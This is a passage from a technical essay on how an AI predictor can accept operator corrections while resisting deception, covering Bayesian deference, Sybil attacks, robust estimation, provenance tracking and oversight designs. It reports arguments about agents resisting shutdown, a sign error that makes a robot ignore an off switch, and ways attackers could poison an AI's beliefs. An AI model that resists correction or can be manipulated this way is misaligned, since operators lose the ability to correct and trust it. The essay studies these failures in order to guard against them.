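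Elga's own rule for imperfect advisers gives the same figure. Under this rule, your probability of being right after a disagreement should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that sort. For two equally good judges this is 50%, and for the predictor here it is 95/140, or 68%. The sort of disagreement includes how confident each party was, which can change the result a lot. Suppose the predictor's 95% is an average over 1,000 questions. It is 99% confident on 800 of them and 79% confident on the other 200, and it is right at those rates. The operator's objection then raises the probability of the operator's answer to only 8% on the 800 easier questions but to 71% on the harder ones, so the predictor changes its answer only on the harder ones.

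| How the predictor responds to the operator | Right answers out of 1,000 | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the operator | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the operator | 950 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighs both, always 95% confident | 950 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighs both, 99% or 79% confident | 972 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

An operator who is less accurate than the predictor can still correct it, as long as the predictor's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong.

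The result also depends on what the operator knows. If the operator has only read the same laboratory report as the predictor, and read it less carefully, the objection may add nothing. If the operator has personally examined the culture plate and is right 99% of the time in such cases, a predictor that was 95% confident in its own answer should become 84% confident in the operator's. If the operator first studied the predictor's answer and the reasons for it, and still puts contamination at 90%, that figure already includes the predictor's evidence. A predictor that trusts the operator's judgement should adopt the 90%, because combining it with its own figure would count its own evidence twice. A correction should therefore state whether the operator had seen the predictor's answer.

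### Trusting someone's decisions

Full deference also runs into difficulty when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose the predictor defers to whoever is the best-informed person in the company, and that person is only 80% sure of being the best informed. The predictor can't adopt that 80% confidence, because it has already assumed that this person is the best informed.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose a weaker principle that avoids the contradiction, with the slogan "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". You defer to someone if, whatever choice you face, you would rather have it made with their probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

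E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is your own average expectation. If you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours must be high too, but the two need not match. Dorst and colleagues also show that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

An example in *Local Trust*, a post based on their paper, shows how the two principles differ. Alice gives the chance of rain as 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Her forecasts are reliable, except that when she says 75%, it rains only 70% of the time. Anyone who knows this should respond to a forecast of 75% by believing 70%, which breaks the rule of full deference. But a person who knows nothing else about tomorrow's weather would still do better to let Alice decide whether to accept a bet on rain, whatever the stakes, than to decide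 without her forecast. They would do better still by using her forecast and correcting for her slight overconfidence.

The operator who is right 90% of the time passes this test only while the predictor has no evidence of its own. If the predictor starts with a 50% probability of contamination, learning that the operator is at least 90% confident of contamination raises that probability to 90%, as total trust requires. If the predictor's own evidence has already made it 95% confident that the batch is clean, the same news raises its probability of contamination to only 32%.

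The operator shouldn't totally trust the predictor either. An operator who is 90% confident of contamination, and then learns that the predictor's estimate is 5%, should also end at 32%. Suppose the company holds back any batch with more than a 20% chance of contamination. If it left the decision to the predictor because the predictor is more accurate overall, it would ship this batch, even though the combined estimate of 32% is above the limit.

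### When the operator has nothing left to teach

A predictor that treats corrections as evidence is not guaranteed to keep heeding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has argued that the same feature is a serious flaw in a plan for AI agents from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the dispute. Under the plan, designers would give an agent the goal of satisfying a person's preferences without telling it what those preferences are, and the agent would infer them from the person's behaviour. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the agent has misunderstood, so it should let the person switch it off.

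Yudkowsky replies that the agent would serve its own goal better by resisting, learning everything the person could reveal about those preferences, and then acting on what it has learned. After that, it learns nothing new from the person's protests. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The problem is most dangerous if the agent's method of inferring preferences is wrong, because the agent will then become confident of the wrong goal. In the post, he imagines an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and needs people only until it learns the colour.

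Russell answered that such an agent would still allow people to switch it off. He also argued that designing a method for learning preferences is much easier than writing the preferences down. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress, but he did not agree that it made a mistaken agent any easier to stop.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to a predictor. A predictor without goals has no reason to resist shutdown, and its operators can retrain it. Facts also differ from preferences, because people have some authority over what they want, but an inspector's opinion doesn't make batch 12 contaminated. Inspectors also keep making new observations, so a predictor can't finish learning from them.

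The statistical part of the argument does carry over. If the predictor already expects a correction, receiving it changes little. Let o be the event that the inspector reports contamination. Since A and o together can't be more probable than A alone,

P(A | o) ≤ P(A) / P(o).

If the predictor gives contamination a probability of 1% and is already 90% sure that the inspector will report contamination, her report can raise the figure to at most 1.1%. This is reasonable if she reports nine batches in ten whatever their condition. But suppose the company kept her complaints for the training data and threw away her approvals. A predictor that failed to allow for this would learn that she complains about everything, and her true reports would have almost no effect.

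### How much deference is warranted

A natural reply is that a good Bayesian defers exactly as much as the evidence warrants, and that nobody should want it to defer more. In the example above, a predictor that weighed the operator's word correctly got 972 answers right, and one that always deferred got 900. Enough contrary evidence will also overturn any belief to which a Bayesian hasn't assigned a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the evidence would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence under every hypothesis it has considered, a capable reasoner will look for a new hypothesis.

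All of this assumes that the predictor's model is right. But when the predictor makes a mistake, it uses the same model that produced the mistake to calculate how much weight the correction deserves. Suppose it is 99% confident on all 1,000 questions, but right only 79% of the time on the 200 harder ones. It then assigns a probability of 8% to the operator's answer in every disagreement and never changes its mind. C falls from 0.84 to 0, and the number of right answers falls from 972 to 950, even though the predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout. Operators mostly need to correct a predictor when its model is wrong, which is also when it is most likely to misjudge their reliability.

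The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar worry about agents in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He thinks an agent is quite likely to infer its overseer's values slightly wrong, because its model will inevitably contain errors, and the two can then become adversaries. He would prefer an agent that switches off simply because the overseer wants it to, whether or not the request contains new evidence. This solution doesn't transfer to beliefs, since a predictor that raised a probability because somebody wanted it higher would no longer be reporting what its evidence supports.

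### Two formal results about obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the cost of obedience mathematically. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order, choosing action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β). Here Q(a) is the action's value to the person, and a larger β means a more erratic person. The robot has to infer the person's preferences from the orders. Its autonomy advantage is

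Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the action ordered].

Δ measures how much better a robot is expected to serve a person than one that always obeys, so it is zero for a robot that never disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns more, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best ones available. It learns more slowly from an erratic person, but eventually has more to gain by disobeying some of that person's orders.

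A predictor has a close equivalent of this guarantee. If it weighs the operator's claims correctly, it should expect to be at least as accurate as if it had copied them, since it could have copied them. But in the model, the person knows their own preferences and errs only in giving orders. An operator may not know whether a batch is contaminated, so the case for obeying a factual claim is weaker than the case for obeying an order.

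The results change when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out action features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. The robot will also follow an order only if some preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice.

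For a predictor, the equivalent of a missing feature is an explanation outside its model class. If batch 12 contains a microbe that appears in none of the predictor's causal models, the predictor can explain the inspector's report only as a mistake or a lie. This supports the Scientist AI's use of a very broad prior, but the prior must also give the true explanation enough probability for a few reports to make it likely.

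Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation). After each order, it infers the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to take the action it was ordered to take. If they often would not, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this helped robots with missing features, and the others eventually did as well as they would have without it. The operators of a predictor could similarly collect corrections that laboratory tests have confirmed, and check how often the predictor had a good explanation for them other than operator error.

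*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that such a check can miss a fault in how the system describes the world. Suppose a robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will seem to predict the person's choices perfectly during the initial period, and afterwards it may choose the bad action every time. A contextualizer that merged the records of two batches could cause a similar error in a predictor, which would then appear to agree with an inspector who was talking about a different batch.

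Carey's main example is a game in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. The gamble is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign and the robot calculates the gamble's value as 2 + 52θ. The gamble then looks better than the safe action for either value of θ, so the robot takes it whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases the robot has this error and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

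Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty calculation also leads it to ignore the switch. If the designers make shutdown automatic, the person can order the safe action and then shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one tries to take the gamble but shuts down in time and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Milli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires the robot to have the correct posterior. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

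A predictor has no incentive to avoid such a switch, but it can respond to a correction in the wrong direction. Suppose the contextualizer misreads an inspector's code for "contaminated" as "clean". The predictor should multiply the odds of contamination by 90 after her report, but it would divide them by 90 instead, lowering the probability from 1% to about 0.01%. If a colleague confirmed the finding with the same code, the probability would fall even further.

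Forcing a probability, or changing the code around the predictor, would work despite this fault, because neither depends on how the predictor interprets the operator. For the same reason, neither protects against an operator who is wrong. Automatic shutdown works so well in Carey's game partly because the person always knows θ. An operator who was right 90% of the time and overrode the predictor whenever they disagreed would lower the predictor's score from 950 right answers to 900.

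### When the predictor is usually right

As predictors improve, they will more often be more accurate than the operators who correct them. This is most likely on questions where both have only public information, such as who will win an election.

Whether a batch is contaminated is a different kind of question, because the inspector may be the only person who has looked at the culture plate. She has facts that the predictor lacks, but the predictor may be better at working out what they imply. She should therefore report what she saw, such as colonies on the plate from a certain sample, as well as what she concluded. As predictors get better at judging evidence, operators' conclusions will add less, but their observations will remain useful.

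How much weight the predictor should give an operator's conclusion depends on how often the operator turns out to be right when the two disagree on that kind of question. The predictor's overall record is a poor guide to this, and the predictor can't find it out by consulting its own beliefs. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If one of them assumed a 70% chance of being right in each disagreement, that friend would eventually become almost certain of being the better judge, without any evidence of it.

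In another of Elga's cases, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably dismiss $280 as absurd, but only if answers that seemed absurd in the past usually turned out to be wrong. Operators can check a predictor's record in the same way. Suppose they collect 200 corrections that the predictor still rated only 1% likely after receiving them. If it is well calibrated, about two of these will turn out to be true. If laboratory tests confirm 60, the predictor is giving its operators' corrections far too little weight.

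Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. This advice suits a predictor's actions better than its beliefs. The company can let an inspector stop a shipment she says is contaminated, even if the predictor gives contamination a low probability. Her statement should change that probability only as much as her record on such questions justifies.

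Disagreements also show which questions to recheck. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the operator and the predictor disagree on 140. If the company could settle each of those with a perfectly accurate test, the only errors left would be on the five questions that both got wrong.

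## Reliability thresholds and independent confirmation

A company can't run a laboratory test on every claim that reaches its predictor. It could let the predictor weigh untested claims by Bayes' rule, or adopt a simpler policy, such as ignoring unreliable sources or acting only when two people agree. The simpler policy sets a reliability threshold, a fixed level of trust or corroboration that a claim must reach before the predictor or its operators act on it.

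### Where the threshold goes

A *source threshold* admits statements only from people whose estimated reliability is high enough. A *confirmation threshold* requires a minimum number of independent sources. An *action threshold* is the probability at which the system asserts a statement or the company acts on it.

An action threshold doesn't have to discard any evidence, because it is applied after the probability is calculated. Suppose that shipping a contaminated batch costs four times as much as holding back a clean one. Holding back is cheaper on average when the probability of contamination is above 20%. The predictor can still report 19% or 21%, and a colleague with different costs can use a different threshold. The company loses information only if it stores "clean" instead of 19% and later reasons from that label.

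Source and confirmation thresholds discard evidence before the predictor weighs it. If five people who are each right 80% of the time report that batch 12 is contaminated, a source threshold of 90% rejects all five reports, however strong they are together. A confirmation threshold of three accepts a claim from three people who are guessing but rejects one from two independent inspectors who are each right 99% of the time, even though the inspectors' agreement should raise the probability of contamination from 1% to 99%.

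A full Bayesian would avoid these errors if it knew how reliable each source was. But its estimates may be wrong, and someone may have deliberately distorted them. A source that is right 99% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 99, and at 99.9% the ratio is 999, so a liar can gain about ten times the influence by building a slightly better record. Weak sources are also dangerous in large numbers. Twenty accounts that each seem to be right 60% of the time can together multiply the odds by more than 3,000, raising a claim's probability from 1% to 97%.

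Suppose instead that the company ignored everyone below 90% reliability and gave everyone else a likelihood ratio of nine. It would discard a lot of honest evidence, but the twenty accounts would have no effect, and a liar would gain no more from a perfect record than from a 90% record.

### Five witnesses, or one witness five times

Suppose again that five people, each right 80% of the time whether or not a batch is contaminated, report contamination in batch 12. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

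1/99 × 4⁵ = 1,024/99, or about 91%.

If four of them only repeated what the other one said, there is one report to count:

1/99 × 4 = 4/99, or about 4%.

The best-known argument for consulting many people is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. With five people who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

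A majority's report of contamination is about 16 times more likely if the batch is contaminated than if it is clean, so it raises a 1% prior to 14%, not 94%. A majority vote is itself a confirmation threshold, and it discards the margin. From the same prior, a vote of three to two for contamination should raise the probability to 4%, four to one to 39%, and a unanimous vote to 91%.

Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, methods or surroundings. Suppose inspectors separately examine the same culture plate, and there is a 2% chance that the laboratory contaminated the plate, so that they all see growth even if the batch is clean. However many inspectors report growth, their agreement can multiply the odds that the batch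 is contaminated by at most 50, which raises a 1% probability to no more than 34%.

One repair is to require only that the inspectors' errors be independent given the shared evidence. For a given plate, one inspector's misreading then makes another's no more or less likely. But the theorem also requires each inspector to be right more often than wrong about that plate, and nearly everyone is wrong about a misleading one. In that case, adding inspectors makes the majority more certain to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

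Most groups fall somewhere between independent witnesses and copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes an approximation by Wu that counts m reports from a common origin as

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones, where ρ is 0 if the reports are independent and 1 if they are copies. For the five witnesses this gives the following results.

| Dependence, ρ | Equivalent independent witnesses | Factor on the odds | Probability of contamination |
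|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 141 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4% |

Even slight dependence between witnesses greatly weakens their combined evidence. At a ρ of 0.1, a thousand witnesses count for about as much as ten independent ones. Someone has to estimate ρ, and an attacker will try to make it look like zero.

If only one inspector has seen the plate, she can supply only one confirmation. If she is right 99% of the time, her report should move a Bayesian predictor from 1% to 50%. A predictor that requires more than one confirmation stays at 1%, so C is zero for every correction that only one person can make.

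### One person with many names

A system that counts confirmations gives attackers a reason to fake them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines this problem in computer networks that copy a task to several machines for protection. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be several. Douceur argues that in practice such attacks are always possible unless some authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

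The obvious alternatives, computational puzzles and vouching, work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all the checks happen at once, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. If a network makes every newcomer solve a puzzle, someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. If the network sets the puzzles at different times, the same computer can solve one after another and pass as any number of members. If a company accepts any source that three existing sources vouch for, three dishonest ones can admit as many false sources as they like.

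*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification requires somebody to check, usually by hand or in person, that each party receives exactly one identity, and to revoke stolen identities. A pharmaceutical company can do this for its 20 inspectors, and their signatures then show which of them sent a report. Nobody does this for the web, so a predictor shouldn't treat ten websites as ten independent sources.

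Certification also shows only that the inspectors are different people, not that their reports are independent. Five certified inspectors may all have read the same plate or been bribed by the same person.

### How many false reports an estimate can survive

Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose nine sensors report the temperature of a freezer. One false reading can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is one in nine. The median, or middle reading, stays within the range of the true readings until five of the nine are false.

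*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves that essentially no estimate that shifts along with the data can stay reliable when more than half the data is false. (Shifting along means that adding ten degrees to every reading adds ten degrees to the estimate.) In one of the paper's examples, the readings are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, together with the same three numbers increased by some large amount. Either group could be the genuine one, and nothing in the data shows which. Robust methods therefore normally need an honest majority, by the same reasoning as in the argument from identical inputs.

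Prior knowledge can remove this limit. If the freezer's temperature must lie between −30°C and 25°C, the operators can use an estimate that never leaves that range, and Davies and Gather note that its breakdown point can be 1. But this rules out only impossible temperatures. If every sensor falsely reports −20°C, the estimate will be −20°C even though the drugs are spoiling. A probability is similarly confined to the range from 0 to 1, so the important question for a predictor is whether false reports can push its probability across an action threshold.

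A predictor that knows more about its sources can also manage without an honest majority. If one sensor has an excellent record and the other eight give random readings, the predictor can follow the reliable one. The median is designed to disregard a lone sensor, so if eight sensors are near the cooling unit and only the ninth is next to the drugs, the median reflects conditions in the wrong part of the freezer.

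### A short list and a few trusted measurements

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked what a learner can recover when honest data are in the minority. A fraction α of the data points comes from the distribution the learner wants to know about. The rest can be anything, including points an adversary chose after seeing the honest ones. If α is one half, the learner may be unable to tell the true data from a shifted copy, but it can return an answer for each. In general, a learner can produce a list of about 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth.

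The method works because false points that closely resemble the honest ones can move the estimate only a little, and the learner can separate out points different enough to move it far. To pass as the honest data, a group of points must make up roughly a share α of the total, and there is room for only about 1/α such groups. If a fifth of the data is honest, the list has about five candidates.

A small trusted dataset can then pick out the right candidate from the list. The number of trusted points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose each trusted point has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate and never rules out the right one. Ten points leave less than a 0.5% chance that any of four wrong candidates survives. For a list of 1,000 candidates, 18 points keep that chance below 0.5%. In some settings, Charikar and colleagues need only one trusted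 point.

The guarantee for estimating averages assumes that the honest points come independently from one distribution with limited spread, and that the trusted points are genuine and come from that same distribution. It also requires enough data and some idea of how small α might be. The error bound grows as α, the honest share, shrinks, so when α is small, an estimate within the bound may still be far from the truth.

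Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can make the error as small as desired, for bell-curve data with the same known spread in every direction. To come within ε standard deviations of the true average, the list needs a length L of about

exp[log²(1/α)/ε²],

and the learner needs about log(L)/ε² trusted points to choose from it. These formulas leave out constant factors. If we set those to 1, with a quarter of the data honest and ε at one half, the list has about 2,200 candidates and the learner needs about 31 trusted points. Estimating d quantities equally well from trusted data alone would take about 4d points, or 4,000 for a thousand quantities. The untrusted data therefore save a great deal of checking when there is a lot to learn, and none when there is a single number to estimate.

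A small privileged channel could therefore be used to choose among rival accounts of the data. Suppose five accounts of which laboratories report honestly each fit about a fifth of a company's records. Trusted tests on a few dozen randomly chosen batches might identify the right account, and so correct the predictor about thousands of batches that nobody retested. If the channel can only choose among these five accounts, a thief who gains access to it can't make the predictor adopt an answer that hardly any of the data supports.

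An honest operator faces the same restriction, which is a serious problem for batch 12. The method recovers general facts, such as a laboratory's accuracy, but may miss an exception that only one person has noticed. If one report in a million is honest, the list may need a million candidates. Corrections also aren't a random sample, since operators make them where they think the predictor is wrong. If all of a company's 30 trusted reports concerned contaminated batches, a method that treated them as a random sample would favour whichever account made contamination most common.

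### Counting each observation once

The predictor can allow for shared origins only if it has information about which reports share one. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use this information when the prompt supplies it. In one example, the prior probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, measures the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and also records that the valve is open, without measuring it. Under the paper's model, Ava's report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 85%. Cleo's report should leave it at 85%. Treating Cleo's report as another measurement as good as Ava's would raise the probability to 94%.

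Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in two ways. The ordinary training supplied the correct probabilities for separate sets of reports. The new training also required the model's answer to stay the same when a report only relayed old evidence, and to change by the correct amount when a new observation arrived. After eight relays that added no evidence, the ordinarily trained models' odds typically shifted by a factor of about three, compared with about 10% under the new training. The new training also reduced errors in responding to new evidence by 41% to 44%, but by only 11% to 14% when the priors and track records were outside the training range.

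A model could ignore relays by responding less to every report, so the researchers checked for this. They showed the models the same person reporting the same result, either from a new measurement or as a copy of an earlier one. Ordinary training produced 3% to 7% of the correct difference between the two cases, and the new training produced 77% to 78%. The models responded to new measurements about as accurately as before, so nearly all of the gain came from ignoring copies.

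This approach works well when only one person can make a true correction. Suppose eight documents repeat a supplier's claim that batch 12 is clean, and an inspector's new measurement contradicts it. The eight documents count as one observation, and the measurement gets the full weight that the inspector's record justifies, even without a second witness.

But the prompts in these experiments stated correctly who had measured and who had copied. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a system can discard new evidence if it mistakes it for a copy. A deceiver could therefore get the inspector's report discarded by making it look like a copy of an old one, or gain influence by labelling copies as new measurements.

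Real documents rarely come with a reliable history. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, gives an example in which every page an agent finds says that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. In a harder version, two chains of citations look separate but end at the same post. Filtering out near-identical text doesn't solve the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* cites work by Lee and Kim in which passages with varied wording evaded such filters and created false corroboration. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems that trace evidence, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of origins. The descriptions it reviewed also didn't establish that anyone would notice altered records.

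### Capping what a source can contribute

Operators who can't trace every report can still limit how much each one counts. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) built a memory for AI agents that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each report changes the probabilities according to its estimated reliability, r.

Singh first estimated r from the wording: "confirmed" scored high and "I think" low. When confident statements tended to be true, this memory gave the right value in every test scenario, compared with 67% for keeping only the latest statement and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. When the false statements were the confident ones, the memory was never right. Anyone can write confidently, and false statements written in an authoritative style received an average r of 0.96.

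Singh therefore capped r at the trust level of the channel through which the report arrived. In a simulation, four trusted reports supported the true value, and up to 50 false ones arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The false value never won, although ten false reports were enough to defeat a simple majority count every time. The protection failed when the channel's trust was above about 0.55. It also failed when the false reports passed through a trusted tool, unless the system traced them to their origin. Singh simulated this tracing but did not build it.

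The cap also blocked true corrections. When Singh sent a correct source through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios.

The update rule helps to explain both results. It gives the reported value a likelihood of r and divides the remaining 1 − r among the alternatives. With only two possible values, a report with an r of 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so it makes the value it reports less likely. The flood of false reports therefore lowers the probability of the false value, but a true correction with an r of 0.3 also lowers the probability of the true one. A deceiver could exploit this by posting the truth 50 times through a channel with an r below 0.5. With two values, a worthless source should have an r of 0.5, which leaves the odds unchanged.

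Singh's cap applies to each message separately, so a large enough number of messages can still win once r is above 0.5. A stronger rule would cap the combined effect of everything from one origin. If L is the largest factor by which one origin may multiply the odds, a lone source can raise a claim from a prior p to an action threshold q only if

L ≥ [q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − p)/p].

Raising the probability of contamination from 1% to 20% takes an L of at least 25. If L is capped at 10, no single person can get batch 12 held back, however good their record, because one report raises the probability only to 9%. Two independent people can raise it to 50%. For claims this unlikely, the cap in effect requires two sources, but one is still enough if the prior is above about 2.4%. With a cap of 25, the inspector could stop the shipment alone, but so could anyone who stole her key.

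A lower threshold for a cheaper action can help. If the company retests any batch above 5%, the inspector's report triggers a new test even with a cap of 10, and the result gives the predictor evidence from a second origin. This works only if there is still something to test. If the inspector saw a broken seal on a container that the supplier has since replaced, nobody can check her report, and the predictor's estimate stays at 9%.

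## Designs that try to secure both properties

If a batch is retested whenever its predicted risk exceeds 5%, an inspector's report can prompt a retest without raising that risk very far. Other designs separate a correction's effect from how likely the predictor rates it to be true. They can let a correction trigger a test, stop an action, or serve as a temporary assumption. They can also give a correction more weight when it adds caution than when it removes it.

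Each design has to cope with a poisoned input, a malicious user and a mistaken overseer. A supplier might poison the input by planting a forged laboratory report in the data, so that a contaminated batch 12 looks clean. A malicious user might be a competitor with an account who types that batch 12 is contaminated when it is clean. A mistaken overseer might be an inspector who mixes up the samples from batch 12, which is clean, and batch 13, which is contaminated, and so reports that batch 12 is contaminated.

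### A correction that orders a test

In the strictest version, an operator's report makes the company test a fresh sample, and the predictor sees only the result. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time, whether or not the batch is contaminated, and the cut-off is 20%. Of 10,000 batches, 100 are contaminated. The inspector reports 90 of those and wrongly reports 99 clean batches as contaminated. Her true and false reports look the same to the predictor, so without a test C + R is 1. The test confirms about 89 of the 90 true reports and refutes 98 of the 99 false ones, so C and R are each 0.99.

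Once the test result is known, the company has little reason to keep ignoring the inspector. A positive test alone raises the probability of contamination from 1% to 50%, and adding her report raises it to 99%. If the test is negative, the probability is only 0.9% even with her report, so she would gain nothing by lying.

To deceive this system, someone has to control the sample, the laboratory or whatever source the check relies on. The competitor's lie only makes the company run one test. A test also reveals the inspector's mistake, provided the laboratory takes a new sample instead of rereading her culture plate. But batch 13 still ships unless the negative result prompts someone to retest everything else she handled that day. The forged report is harder to catch because it matches the predictor's existing estimate. Nobody objects, so nobody orders a test, and only routine tests of randomly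 chosen batches would expose it.

The design requires time and laboratory capacity, which an attacker can exhaust. If impostors send 1,000 false alarms and the laboratory can run only 200 tests, a randomly chosen report has a 17% chance of being tested. R stays high, but C falls from 0.99 to about 0.17. The company could test the most credible reports first or accept only signed ones, but the result would again depend on trust in the sender.

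A design could also let the predictor choose the tests. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose that a Scientist AI suggest experiments according to how much they are likely to reduce its uncertainty, and that people carry them out. If a predictor gives contamination a probability of 48%, it expects a perfect test to provide about one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. At 1% it expects 0.08 bits from the same test, and at one in a million about 0.00002. A predictor that is confidently wrong therefore gives the lowest priority to the tests that would reveal its mistake, so operators need the power to order a test regardless of how much the predictor expects to learn from it.

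The 2025 paper proposes this cycle of experiments but doesn't test it. Simpler checks of the same kind have already appeared in the web search that led Gemini 3 to accept the date and in OpenAI's example of the invoice-paying agent.

### An assumption beside an estimate

The system could instead give two answers, one that assumes the operator is right and one that reports its own estimate. The Scientist AI's scaffold could do this by querying the predictor twice, first with "batch 12 is contaminated" as an assumption and then with only a record that the inspector said so.

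Suppose the company asks how likely a patient is to fall ill if it ships the batch. The probability is 60% if the batch is contaminated and 0.1% if it is clean. After the inspector reports contamination, the system would show 60% on the assumption that she is right, and 29% as its own estimate. Without her report, its own estimate would be 0.7%.

The forged laboratory report lowers the system's own estimate but barely affects the 60%, because the report is about this batch, not about what contamination does to patients. So an operator who knows the truth can get a useful answer even when the predictor is wrong about the batch. The competitor can get an alarming figure by assuming contamination, but can't change anyone else's answer. When the inspector is mistaken, the gap between the two figures at least shows how much depends on her claim.

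Somebody still has to choose between the figures. The conditional answer takes any claim as given, and deception can distort the system's own estimate as easily as before, so showing both doesn't raise C + R for either. A deceiver only has to get the 60% copied into a spreadsheet without the assumption behind it. A program that reads one number and discards the other would make the same mistake even if nobody were trying to deceive anyone.

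The 2025 paper also recommends rejecting questions whose premise is contradictory, and possibly those whose premise is merely very improbable, especially if harm could result. A contradictory question has no defined answer, which an attacker might exploit. If the predictor rejected any premise it considered less likely than one in a thousand, ordinary reports about batch 12 would pass. But it would refuse an operator who had found a microbe it considered a one-in-a-million possibility, even though such a badly mistaken estimate is the kind of error that most needs correcting. Bengio and colleagues also allow the system to refer such a question to a person, which helps if that person can check the claim.

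### Stopping the action

An inspector with a stop button can keep batch 12 in the warehouse even though the predictor still puts the probability of contamination at 1%. The competitor can't use the button without breaking into it, and the supplier's forged report can't release a batch that the inspector has stopped. But the inspector might stop the wrong batch by mistake, and the button covers only the actions that someone thinks to stop. If the contaminated ingredient also went into batch 14, the predictor will still rate that batch as safe.

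The Scientist AI's guardrail is an automatic version of the button. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% probability. The scaffold then queries the predictor for the probability that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The result is 30%, so the scaffold withholds the prediction from the user.

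The exact rule compares releasing the answer with withholding it:

increase = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld.

The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase is at least α. It can apply the same test to an action that another AI system proposes, if there is a safe default. Suppose another system proposes shipping batch 12, and the default is to hold it and send patients a different batch, which carries the usual 0.1% risk of illness. With α at 5, the scaffold blocks the shipment if the probability of contamination is above about 21%.

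| Evidence the predictor has | Probability of contamination | Probability of illness if shipped | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 1% | 0.7% | 2.0 | Ship |
| The inspector's report | 48% | 29% | 6.0 | Hold |
| Her report and a forged all-clear | 8.3% | 5.1% | 4.0 | Ship |

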